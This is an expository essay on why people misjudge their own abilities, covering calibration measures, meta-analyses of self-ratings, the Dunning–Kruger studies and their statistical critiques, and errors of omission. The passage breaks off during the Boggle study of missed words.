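# Why self-assessment is hard: missing information, biased feedback and the limits of self-knowledge

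## What accurate self-assessment requires and how far people fall short

Self-assessment is a person's judgment of their own skill, or of how well they did or will do on a particular task. People rely on such judgments when choosing a career, deciding whether to rewire the kitchen or call an electrician, and telling a teacher that they have understood. For decades, researchers in psychology, education, medicine and management have compared these judgments with test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings, and have usually found weak agreement.

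It is hard to know how good you are at something. A man who wonders whether he drives well can count his accidents, but accidents are rare, and plenty of bad drivers have had none. He can think back over his driving, but he noticed only what he knew to look for, so he can't remember the cyclist he never saw. He could compare himself with other drivers, but he watches each of them for only a few seconds. His passengers could tell him, but they are mostly too polite.

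In *Faulty Self-Assessment* (*Social and Personality Psychology Compass*, 2008), the psychologists Travis Carter and David Dunning argued that judging one's own competence is difficult in itself, whatever the person's character, because people's surroundings do not supply the facts they need. Dunning drew on that paper in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), where he wrote that people repeatedly fail to work out what they do not know, and that nobody should demand "magical awareness" of it. In a podcast interview (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript*), he said that the world "gives us misinformation, or doesn't give us crucial information". The account below adds details from these later statements to the 2008 argument.

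1. To judge how good one is at something, one needs certain categories of information: what a right answer looks like, which solutions and risks were there to find, what counts as doing the thing well, how well other people do it, and what would have happened had one acted differently.
2. People lack much of this information, and often they could not get it by trying harder.
3. Feedback does not make up the lack. Results reach people for only some of their choices, and other people keep much of their criticism to themselves.
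4. A judgment is accurate only by luck when the judge lacks the information it depends on and nothing later supplies it.
5. Therefore nobody should expect people's self-assessments to be accurate.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Know Thy Self*, Dunning named several barriers to getting the information self-assessment requires in a talk: colleagues find it hard to give honest criticism, people never see the full range of human skill to compare with their own, and many fields have no clear definition of excellence.

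The premise that a judgment needs evidence is close to common sense, so the argument depends mainly on two factual claims, that people lack the evidence and that feedback fails to provide it. These claims do not hold everywhere. A basketball player practising free throws sees whether each ball goes in, and Dunning himself offers that case as a possible exception. Self-assessment should therefore be poorer the more evidence people lack. Researchers can check this, provided they are clear about what counts as poor self-assessment.

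### Several ways to be wrong about oneself

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" for faults that Moore and Healy (2008) separated into three. Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is on an absolute scale, as when a student expects eight right answers out of ten and gets five. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is exact, as when a person gives ranges that she is 90% certain contain the true figures, but half of them do not. A person can show one of these faults and the opposite of another. Suppose the student who expected eight right answers also guessed that her classmates would average nine, but they too averaged five. She overestimated her score and underestimated her rank.

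Other measures apply when people state their confidence in each answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. If a person is well calibrated, the answers she gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well she gives higher confidence to her right answers than to her wrong ones, whatever her average confidence. To measure both, suppose a person answers *n* questions. For each answer, let *c* be her stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

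Confidence gap = average of *c* − average of *y*

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

AUROC = share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half

A positive confidence gap means the person is overconfident on average. A gap of zero does not prove calibration, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. For example, someone who is 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the other half, but gets 70% of each half right, has a gap of zero.

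The Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and rises with both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, which means people get the best expected score by stating their true probability of being right. If that probability is *p*, the expected score for stating *c* is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

Here, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

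Suppose a woman answers ten quiz questions and gets five right. Her confidence was 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 80% in the right answers, and 85%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 55% in the wrong ones. Her average confidence is 80% and her success rate is 50%, so she is overconfident by 30 points. But in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, she was more confident in the right one. The exception is the pair with the right answer at 80% and the wrong answer at 85%. Her squared errors add up to 0.065 on the right answers and 2.5 on the wrong ones, so her Brier score is 2.565 ÷ 10, or about 0.257.

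| | Confidence gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidences as stated | +30 points | 0.257 | 0.96 |
| Her confidences with 30 points off each | 0 | 0.167 | 0.96 |
| Someone who says 50% every time | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Her Brier score is slightly worse than that of someone who knew only that half the answers would be right and wrote 50% beside each one. But she knows much more than he does about which answers to trust. Subtracting the same amount from each of her confidence ratings would correct them, whereas raising or lowering all of his would not show which of his answers were right.

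### How large the shortfall is

Researchers usually study self-assessment across many people by collecting a self-rating from each person, measuring everyone's performance, and computing the correlation *r* between the two. An *r* of 1 means that ratings rise exactly in step with results, and an *r* of 0 means that ratings do not predict results. Like AUROC, the correlation does not detect an error that shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount. If every student in a class overrated their mark by exactly 30 points, *r* would still be 1. Zell and Krizan (2014) warn in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* that their own results therefore cannot show whether people overrate or underrate themselves, or by how much.

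In 1982 the psychologists Mabe and West pooled 55 studies containing 267 correlations between self-ratings and performance. Zell and Krizan report that they averaged .29, with a standard deviation of .25. If self-ratings and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of .29 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59 times in 100. If the correlations themselves follow a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, roughly one in eight would fall below zero, though some of the spread must be noise from small samples.

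The average correlation also varied widely by skill. Dunning lists Mabe and West's figures: .47 for athletic tasks, .33 for skilled technical knowledge, .28 for job interviews, .20 for mechanical expertise, .17 for both medical tasks and interpersonal ability, and .04 for managerial skill. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the higher self-rating was better, you would be right about 66 times in 100 for athletic tasks and 51 times for managerial skill.

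Dunning has offered two explanations for this ordering. In 2011 he attributed it to how far judging a skill depends on having it. Sinking a free throw takes good technique, but anyone watching can see it miss, whereas someone who lacks the skill of managing may also lack the means to judge it. *Picture Imperfect*, an article he co-wrote for Scientific American, instead attributes the ordering to feedback, which is constant and immediate for athletes but occasional, late and ambiguous for people in complex social situations. Both explanations concern information, so either would fit Carter and Dunning's account, and the correlations alone cannot distinguish between them.

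In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses. They included only those that compared self-perceived ability with an outside criterion and whose participants averaged over 13 years old. Iowa State University (2014), where Krizan worked, put the number of people behind the synthesis at more than 330,000, although some appear in more than one meta-analysis. The average correlation was again .29, with a standard deviation of .11. Mabe and West's meta-analysis is one of the 22, so the two results are not fully independent, but removing it would not change the average.

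The 22 correlations ranged from .09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, to .63, for competence in a language. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* gives Zell and Krizan's explanation that speakers of a foreign language find out at once whether the listener understood, while people seldom hear how well they read faces. This pattern fits the argument, but the highest correlation comes from a single meta-analysis of language learners.

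Athletics fits the pattern less well. The two sports meta-analyses in the synthesis average .31, slightly below the .33 for academic ability, so they don't reproduce the clear lead athletes had in Mabe and West's figures. This may be because at least one of the two dealt with self-confidence about performing, which is not quite the same as a rating of one's skill.

Zell and Krizan also compared conditions within and between the meta-analyses:

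| Comparison | Average correlation | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a specific skill, against a broad one | .28 against .18 | 7 |
| Objective score, against another person's evaluation | .30 against .22 | 4 and 4 |
| Familiar task, against an unfamiliar one | .32 against .26 | 2 |
| Task of low, medium or high complexity | .32, .21 and .20 | 2 |
| Rating made after the task, against before it | .29 against .27 | 4 |

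Most of these differences fit what Carter and Dunning would expect, which is that people judge themselves better when the standard is definite and the task is familiar. But the differences are small, several depend on two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test them for significance. They also note that noisy measures of performance lower the correlation with self-assessments, even when people know themselves perfectly well. A supervisor's rating is noisier than a count of right answers, and performance on a complex task is harder to score than performance on a simple one.

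Measurement error accounts for part of the gap between self-ratings and performance, but a large part remains. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the self-rating × reliability of the performance measure). If each had a reliability of .7, an observed correlation of .29 would imply a true one of about .41. Actual corrections are about that size or smaller. In the ten of the 22 meta-analyses with both raw and corrected values, the average correlation rose from .27 to .35 after correction.

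The most informative row of the table may be the one about timing. People judge their performance on a test only .02 more accurately after taking it than before, even though by then they have seen the questions and felt where they struggled. Zell and Krizan found this surprising, and suggested that people's existing opinion of themselves affects how hard the task feels while they are doing it. Doing a task seems to give people little information about how well they did it. This supports Carter and Dunning, since the driver in the earlier example has plenty of experience.

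### Missing facts, unused facts and vanity

A student who expects a high mark and gets a low one may have misjudged her performance for several reasons, and the error looks the same from outside in each case. She may have lacked information, because she had misunderstood a theorem and could not have discovered this from the exam. She may have neglected information she had, such as three earlier low marks that she never thought to consult. Or she may have remembered those marks but, wanting to think well of herself, decided that the examiner was harsh.

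Vanity is the familiar explanation for inaccurate self-assessment. According to UCLA Anderson Review, most experts believe that people naturally want to judge themselves positively and skew what they learn to do so. Dunning cites work by Ames and Kammrath, who found that narcissists think they are better than others at reading people's intentions and emotions, regardless of how well they actually do. But their ratings were just as sensitive to real performance as anyone else's. In the terms of the quiz, vanity widened the confidence gap but did not affect discrimination. This evidence covers only one trait and one kind of skill, and vanity can also lower a correlation across people if some inflate their ratings more than others do. Still, the finding suggests that removing vanity would leave much of the inaccuracy in place.

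There is also evidence that people neglect information they already have about themselves. Hacker and colleagues followed students through a psychology course, and Dunning reports that the strong students got better at predicting their marks from test to test, while the weak ones stayed as optimistic as before, even though they had their earlier marks. In another study that Dunning describes, he and two colleagues showed business students how they had scored on emotional intelligence and then offered them a half-price book on the subject. The book appealed to 64% of those in the top quarter and 19% of those in the bottom quarter. Some of the low scorers may have cared less about emotional intelligence. But results like these rule out the hopeful reading of Carter and Dunning, in which people would see themselves accurately if they were given the facts.

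Carter and Dunning's argument requires only that missing information be enough to make self-assessment inaccurate, however much neglect and vanity also contribute. This is a strength, because even a completely honest and diligent person will misjudge themselves if the necessary facts are out of reach. It also means that remedies for conceit and neglect, such as modesty and consulting one's record, are not enough, because neither supplies missing information, such as the presence of a cyclist the driver did not see.

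The differences between domains do not show how much each cause contributes. Language learners get clear feedback, which fits the missing-information explanation, but their standards are also definite enough to leave little room for flattering interpretation. Zell and Krizan mention both the feedback and the standards.

Missing information cannot by itself explain why people err toward overconfidence. The person who wrote 50% beside every answer had no idea which ones were right, yet his confidence gap was zero. Ignorance makes a judgment uninformative without making it too high. People can even allow for ignorance they cannot describe. Dunning notes that architects learn to calculate how much concrete a building needs to stay up and then use eight times that amount. Carter and Dunning can explain overconfidence by missing information only if people also fail to make such an allowance, which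 is a form of neglect, or if the facts they are missing are mostly unflattering.

Under the second possibility, people can be honest and diligent and still misjudge themselves. Zell and Krizan cite research showing that feedback from other people leans towards praise, and that those who receive it tend to take it as a sign of ability rather than politeness. If a cook's guests compliment the dishes they liked and keep quiet about the rest, she has real evidence that she cooks well, but she will overrate herself by believing it.

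## When judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it

People can miss their own mistakes even when nobody is hiding them, because seeing a mistake sometimes takes the same skill as avoiding it. A lack of skill then both causes the error and keeps the person from noticing it, which psychologists call the double burden. The claim comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the paper that gave the Dunning–Kruger effect its name.

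In one kind of puzzle they used, for example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule?

1. A student believes that you test a rule by looking for cases that fit it.
2. The rule mentions vowels and odd numbers, so he turns over the A and the 7.
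3. He checks his answer by asking whether these two cards could show the rule at work. Both could, so he is satisfied.
4. He counts the puzzle among those he got right.

The right answer is A and 4. A vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 7 could, because the rule allows consonants to have odd numbers too. To notice his mistake, the student would have to understand that testing a rule means looking for cases that could break it. If he had understood that, he would have picked the 4 to begin with.

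Checking again won't help him, because he will check his answer with the same idea that produced it. He is neither careless nor vain. A student who knew the right method but picked the 7 in haste would catch her mistake on a second look. Having a method also matters, because someone with no idea how to test a rule would pick cards at random and know that she was guessing.

### Four studies at Cornell

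Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. In the humour test, students were scored on how closely their ratings of 30 jokes matched those of professional comedians. Because taste in jokes is debatable, the other three tests had definite right answers. The table shows how the bottom quarter did on each test.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Where they placed themselves | Right answers | Right answers by their own estimate |
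|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic, from a law school entrance guide | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

Kruger and Dunning report that the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, ahead of about 12% of the students tested, but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The top quarter underestimated their rank. On the grammar test, they knew almost exactly how many answers they had right, but placed themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th.

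These figures show that weak students misjudged themselves, but not why. Two follow-ups tested the cause more directly. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the bottom and top quarters and had each student mark five classmates' tests. Top students' marks correlated with the true scores at .66 on average, compared with .37 for bottom students. Vanity can't easily explain the difference, since they were marking other people's work. But the groups were small, at 19 and 17 students, and five tests give only a rough measure of how well a student marks.

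Each student then looked at their own test again. The top students ranked themselves higher than before, apparently because they had assumed that their classmates knew what they knew. The bottom students did not rank themselves lower, even though they had just seen a range of work that was mostly better than their own.

The other follow-up used the card puzzles. After the test, half the students spent ten minutes on a lesson in solving them, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then went back through their answers, marked each one right or wrong, and rated themselves again. The 19 students from the bottom quarter who had the lesson lowered their estimate from 5.3 puzzles solved to 1.0. They also lowered their estimated placement on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, and their rating of their general logical ability from the 55th to the 44th. The 18 students from the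 bottom quarter who had no lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 puzzles to 6.3.

The lesson probably didn't lower their ratings just by hinting that they had failed, since top students who took the same lesson raised their estimates of their test placement from the 78th percentile to the 87th. Learning the right method seems to have let students see which of their old answers were wrong, as the double burden implies.

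The card study reveals less about discrimination, because students in the bottom quarter had hardly any right answers to pick out. Kruger and Dunning counted how many of the ten answers each student correctly marked as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students averaged 9.3 and the untrained 3.5, but marking all ten answers as wrong without looking at them would have produced an average of 9.7. These students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles but claimed 5.5, which also suggests that many of them were following a wrong method, like the student with the A and the 7, rather than guessing.

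### Exams, debates and a hundred dollars

Undergraduates may not care how well they judge themselves on a psychologist's quiz, so Dunning and three colleagues studied 141 students who had just sat a course exam. They reported in 2003 that students who did badly greatly overestimated both their rank and their number of right answers. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) repeated the study with 124 students on another course in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. The bottom quarter ranked at the 15th percentile but placed themselves at the 61st. They expected about 30 marks out of 40 and got about 22.

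Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied a college debating tournament where competitors heard no results until six rounds were over. After each round, debaters guessed whether their team had won. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter overestimated too, claiming 95% and winning 77%. Guessing the result requires judging which side argued better, which is itself a debating skill, so the double burden should apply here.

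The same researchers then tested whether people know how badly they have done but won't admit it. At a shooting competition, they gave 46 people, nearly all of them gun owners, a ten-question quiz on firearms and safety. They paid everyone $5 and promised to double it for some if their average confidence came within five points of their score. Overall, confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 points, and the money did not reduce the gap. In another study, 57 undergraduates took a logic test, and the experimenter promised some of them $100 for stating exactly how many of their 20 answers were right. Nobody won the money, and the offer did not make their estimates more accurate. A third group of students expected to defend their answers to a professor, and if anything they became more confident.

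These experiments make deliberate boasting an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against self-deception, because people who have talked themselves into a flattering belief can't drop it for money. The groups were also small, and the $100 prize was hard to win honestly, since even someone who knew the exact chance that each answer was right would often misjudge their total score by one or two.

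Some evidence suggests that motivation matters. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, had men and women solve visual puns and afterwards varied how personally relevant the task seemed. When it seemed less relevant, poor performers overrated themselves less. Because they had already finished the puns, the change in relevance cannot have affected their skill, so lack of skill doesn't account for the whole error.

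### How the same figures arise without a double burden

Critics have a simpler explanation, which assumes only that people have a vague idea of how they rank and tend to think well of themselves.

Suppose that self-placements correlate with actual percentiles at *r* = .3, that both have the same spread, and that people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average. The true average percentile is 50. The standard formula for predicting one score from another then gives:

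Expected self-placement = 65 + .3 × (actual percentile − 50)

Bottom quarter (average 12.5): 65 − 11.25 = 53.75

Top quarter (average 87.5): 65 + 11.25 = 76.25

The bottom quarter will place itself near the 54th percentile, 41 points too high, and the top quarter near the 76th, 11 points too low. Everyone in the example follows the same formula, though, and nobody has a special deficit.

When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If you pick out the people with the lowest scores, their self-placements will be closer to average than their scores are.

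Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and replied that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large as their top quarter's. In the worked example it is 3.7 times as large, because regression produces both errors and general optimism makes the bottom quarter's larger than the top's.

Random data also produce part of the pattern. In Fortune (2023), one of the critics describes how he and his colleagues invented 1,154 people and gave each a random test score and a random self-ranking. When these people are split into quarters by test score, the average self-ranking in each quarter is near the 50th percentile, so the bottom quarter appears to overrate itself by about 37 points and the top quarter appears to underrate itself by as much.

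| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Self-placement, random data | about 50 | about 50 |
| Self-placement, worked example | 54 | 76 |
| Self-placement, Ehrlinger's exam | 61 | 73 |

Ehrlinger's exam takers fit this account closely. The bottom quarter's actual percentile was 15 and the top quarter's was 87, and self-placements rose by about 0.17 points for every point of actual rank between them. A straight line between those two groups predicts that the middle half of the class would place themselves at the 67th percentile, and they chose the 69th. If low scorers had a special inability to judge their own performance, their self-placements should lie well off the line that fits everyone else, and they don't.

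Raw scores show a similar pattern. According to an article in Scientific American, the bottom quarter in the 1999 logic study got about 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter about 17, and both guessed about 14. The weak students overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points, and the strong students underestimated theirs by about 15. The class as a whole estimated its average score almost perfectly, but the students had no sense of whether they personally were above or below it.

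Luck on the test is one kind of noise that can weaken the link between self-placements and results. The lowest scorers will include some people who were tired or happened to get questions that didn't suit them. Their self-placements may be reasonable for their skill but look inflated beside that day's score. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, Krueger and Mueller (2002) measured how unreliable their tests were and corrected for it in two sets of data, and a good deal of the misjudgment disappeared.

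Self-placements are also noisy, because people may have so little idea of their rank that they fall back on a default such as "a bit above average". Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) argued that skilled and unskilled people are about equally bad at placing themselves, and that the default depends on how hard the task feels. On tasks that seemed hard, everyone placed themselves low, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best looked far too modest. Lowering the average self-placement in the worked example from 65 to 35 has this effect. The bottom quarter then place themselves at the 24th percentile and the top quarter at the 46th.

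Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs of the double burden that neither regression nor optimism would produce. If unskilled people have especially poor insight, self-ratings should follow measured ability less closely among low scorers. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) defines the effect this way, as a correlation that gets stronger as ability rises. A graph of self-ratings against measured ability should then show more scatter among low scorers, or a bend in the line. Gignac and Zajenkowski found little sign of either and concluded that the effect is mostly an artefact.

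### What the replies rule out

Ehrlinger, Dunning and their colleagues answered the point about luck by comparing the same students' rankings on two exams taken five weeks apart, which correlated at .52. To estimate what a perfectly reliable exam would have shown, they divided the slope linking self-placement to actual rank by .52. The bottom quarter's overplacement fell only from 49 points to about 44, and their overestimate of their raw score fell from 8.4 marks to 7.2. In the debate study, where judges' scores were more consistent, the correction made almost no difference.

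Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites another way to remove the effect of luck. Feld and colleagues (2017) asked economics students to estimate their exam performance, but sorted them into skill groups by their grades in earlier courses, so bad luck on the exam could not put a student in the bottom group. Weak students still overestimated their performance, though by somewhat less.

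So bad luck on the test is not the main cause. But neither method accounts for the vagueness of self-placements. Dividing a slope of 0.17 by .52 gives about 0.32, which is almost the slope in the worked example, where nobody suffers a double burden. The corrected figures are still what we would expect if everyone knew little about their rank and leaned towards optimism.

Some critics now claim that the original finding is backwards. According to the University of Bath, Chris Dawson and David de Meza allowed for randomness in both test scores and predictions in a *Psychological Review* paper, and found that the most able people are the most overconfident. For that to be true, self-estimates would have to rise by more than one mark for each extra mark of true skill. In Ehrlinger's exam data, they rose by only about 0.4, even after correction. The reversal may hold in the large replication datasets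 that Dawson and de Meza analysed, but it depends heavily on how one models the errors.

The recent paper *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* argues instead that the pattern can't be an artefact. It reports that autistic participants judged their analytic thinking more accurately than others did, and argues that an artefact would be equally large in both groups. But an artefact needn't be equally large, because its size depends on how optimistic a group is and how vague its self-knowledge is, and groups can differ in both.

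### Confidence in single answers

A person's guess at their total score or rank is a single number that may be accurate by luck. If people instead rate their confidence in each of ninety answers, researchers can test whether unskilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, without subtracting scores from self-estimates.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) measured skill separately from self-assessment in 151 students and graduates. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose between two candidates to fill the gap. They first solved 48 puzzles to measure their skill. They then solved 90 more, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and finally estimated their rank and overall score. The study sorted people by skill using only the first 48 puzzles, so luck on the other 90 could not affect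 the sorting.

The familiar pattern appeared, with less skilled people overrating themselves more. The researchers then measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, called meta-*d*′, uses the same units as *d*′, a standard measure of how well someone does the task itself. If a person's confidence draws on all the information behind their answers, the two should be equal. This gave three results:

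- Poor performers discriminated worse. The rank correlation between *d*′ and meta-*d*′ was .66.
- They were no worse at using the information they had. The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ showed no reliable relation to skill.
- They were less confident than good performers. The weakest averaged about 2.3 out of 4, the same rating that the best performers gave to their wrong answers.

McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to less skilled people overrating themselves. Differences in performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern, while differences in discrimination and confidence slightly reduced it. They concluded that they had refuted the double burden.

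That conclusion is too broad. The study does refute the idea that unskilled people have a separate defect in monitoring their own thinking. But Kruger and Dunning's argument can also mean that a person who lacks the information to answer a question lacks the information to check the answer. McIntosh and colleagues accept this simpler claim, but regard it as obvious and psychologically uninteresting. The argument that missing information makes self-assessment hard relies on this claim, and doesn't require any defect in how people use the information they have.

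Poor performers can be less confident than good performers and still be more overconfident. Someone who is 60% sure and right 40% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points, while someone who is 90% sure and right 85% of the time is overconfident by only 5. The ratings from 1 to 4 were not probabilities, so we can't use them to calculate this gap. The weakest participants performed barely above chance but still rated themselves near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues think this reflects how people use such scales, and they may be right.

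The same difficulty affects *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (2026), in which McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues tested 537 British adults on biology and probability and asked how confident they were in each answer. People who knew less were also less confident, and those most sceptical of vaccines were less confident than others. This is strong evidence against the stereotype of the ignorant person who is surer than the expert, but it does not show whether the less knowledgeable were as unsure as they should have been.

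The 2026 paper also describes a survey that shows how much the form of the question matters. Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid-19 and asked them to rate their knowledge out of ten. The bottom quarter scored about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves at about seven, so by this measure the least informed overrated themselves most. Yet when the same people rated their certainty about each answer, the least informed were considerably less certain than the best informed. They had some sense of their ignorance on individual questions, but their overall ratings didn't reflect it.

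Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) offer the best evidence for the double burden from outside Dunning's circle. They modelled a rational person who starts with an expectation about how well she will do and revises it based on how each answer seems to have gone. If those signs are unreliable, she will stay close to her initial expectation, so if she does badly she will overestimate herself even without vanity. Dunning reports that they tested versions of the model in two studies of logic and grammar, each with more than 3,500 people. In the version that fitted best, poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right.

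### What survives

People cite Kruger and Dunning's finding in support of several claims, some stronger than others. The weakest is that low performers overestimate themselves. This holds for many ordinary tests, even if the explanation is statistical. Dunning points out that critics dispute its cause, and that a weak medical student who expects a good grade is wrong whatever the cause. But the claim fails on tasks that feel so hard that everyone rates themselves low.

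It is much less certain that low performers overestimate themselves by more than vague self-knowledge and general optimism would predict. Correcting for luck doesn't settle the question, and the group averages in Ehrlinger's exam fit a single straight line. According to McIntosh and colleagues in 2026, some studies that looked for a bend in such a line have found real extra misjudgment among poor performers, but it was too small to matter in practice and confined to a few extreme cases.

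The best-supported claim is that low performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This pattern appears in the marking of classmates' grammar tests, in Jansen's models and in the experiment that McIntosh and colleagues designed to test the double burden. If a teacher asks her pupils which of their answers to recheck, the weakest will identify their wrong answers less reliably than the strongest.

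Poor discrimination alone doesn't make anyone overconfident. But both sides of the dispute agree that low skill and high confidence go together when people systematically follow a wrong rule. Dunning describes a study in which people estimated what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. Some people assume that the money grows by £5 every year and are quite sure that the answer is £200, when it is actually £265. Others have no theory and know that they don't know the answer. McIntosh and colleagues (2022) also make an exception for people who systematically follow a wrong rule.

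The student who turned over the A and the 7 is an example of this exception. He uses a wrong rule to reach a definite answer, then uses the same rule to check it, so the answer looks right to him. The double burden explains overconfidence better when people hold mistaken rules like his than when they are merely unsure. This may be why the card puzzles produced such an extreme result. It may also be why the weakest participants in the shapes experiment, who had only two options and often no clear reason to prefer either, gave middling ratings.

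### Judging what you cannot do

Kruger and Dunning expect the double burden only where knowing how to judge a performance is most of what it takes to produce one, as in grammar or logic. Basketball also takes physical ability, so a coach may understand the game perfectly and still know that he can't dunk. A golfer whose ball hits a parked car can tell the shot was bad without any golfing skill. People must also know enough to come up with an answer before they overrate themselves. Few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because they can't even begin.

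If this is right, people should assess themselves better on skills they can judge without having. Kruger and Dunning cite Felson (1981), who found that football players thought they had more "football sense" than their teammates. Reading a game well is a skill of judgment, and a player who lacks it may not notice the openings he failed to see. Under the double burden, he should judge his sprinting better, since he can see who reaches the line first. But "football sense" is also vague, and each player can define it by whatever he does well, so an inflated rating would not prove that he lacked the skill to judge himself. The high correlation for athletic tasks in Mabe and West's figures fits the prediction, though the later data do not show the same advantage for sports over other skills.

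Other evidence suggests that overestimation is a poor test of when judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Before their study of shape puzzles, McIntosh and some of his colleagues had people point at a dot or remember where it had been. The least skilled overestimated themselves the most, even though these simple movement and memory tasks are very different from grammar. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* reports a similar pattern for looks, though nobody needs to be good-looking to judge a face. Vague self-knowledge and optimism could produce the pattern in all these cases. A fair test would compare how well people tell their good attempts from their bad ones in skills where they can see the result and in skills where they can't.

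Many skills also combine physical technique with knowledge of the correct procedure. Dunning cites a study by Vnuk and colleagues (2006) of 95 medical students learning one such skill, resuscitating patients. Thirty-six failed the assessment, and only three of those realised it at the time. After watching a video of themselves, 17 did. For about 14 students, the missing information was a view of their own actions. The other 19 still did not recognise that they had failed.

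## Errors of omission and the things a person never thought of

A nurse who has just dressed a wound can review everything she did and find nothing wrong. She may still have done the job badly, because she left out a precaution she had never heard of. Even skilled people make these errors of omission, in which they miss a solution, step or risk without knowing it.

On many tasks, performance is a fraction:

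Share found = number of things found ÷ number of things there were to find

A person knows how many answers she found, but she can only guess how many there were, because the total includes the ones she missed. In the word game Boggle, for example, players look for words in a grid of 16 letters. Someone who finds *knife*, *ink*, *fin* and *lop* in the puzzle that Dunning printed in 2011 knows that she has four words, but not whether there were five to find or fifty. Dunning gives the total, 15, in a footnote.

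One of the words she missed is *mink*, which she would recognise as soon as anyone pointed it out. She has the skill to check that answer but didn't think of it, so her difficulty isn't quite the double burden. She also missed *nim* and *kop*, which she may not know, so a small vocabulary can cause omissions too.

Omissions also help to explain why people tend to be overconfident, which missing information alone doesn't explain. The words a player misses in a word game can only count against her, so she will overestimate her performance unless she allows for words she can't name.

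### The blind cord and the houseplant

Dunning's example is a couple making their home safe for a new baby. They know they need gates on the stairs and a barrier round the fireplace, and they wonder whether to do something about the electrical sockets. The question about the sockets is a known unknown, because they know they lack the answer, so they look it up and fit covers. Then they bring the baby home, confident that the house is safe. It has never occurred to them that a baby can strangle on the cord of a window blind or eat a poisonous houseplant. These dangers are unknown unknowns, relevant facts that the couple don't know they are missing.

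When the couple know they don't know something, they can look it up, but nothing prompts them to ask about the blind cord. Their confidence may mislead them more as they work through their list, because they can see that they have dealt with everything on it but can't see how much it leaves out.

Engineers had long used the idea of "unknown unknowns" before Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase notorious in 2002 when he spoke about terrorist threats. They learn to test a system against every contingency they can think of, hoping to expose some they haven't thought of. They also build in spare strength, as some architects do when they use eight times the concrete they calculate. This safety margin protects against dangers nobody has listed, provided the extra strength is of a kind that helps against them.

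### Eighteen words or a hundred and fifty-four

In 2005, Deanna Caputo and Dunning tested whether people have any sense of what they have missed. They gave participants three Boggle puzzles, with three minutes for each, and asked them to rate how well they had done. Some participants got puzzles that contained many more words than others did. The researchers then told everyone about the words they had missed and asked for new ratings.

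On average, participants thought they had missed 18 words, when they had actually missed 154. Those who guessed higher numbers had not missed more words. The correlation between the guesses and the number of words missed was −.15, too weak to distinguish from zero.

Suppose someone found 40 words and estimated that she had missed 18. She would think she had found 69% of the total, but if she had actually missed 154, she found only 21%. She allowed for words she hadn't seen, but for far too few. The architects' rule of multiplying by eight would have raised her estimate to 144, which happens to be close to the actual number.

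Caputo and Dunning also calculated how much weight participants gave to the words they had found and the words they had missed. A positive weight means people rated themselves higher as the number of those words rose, and a negative weight means the opposite.

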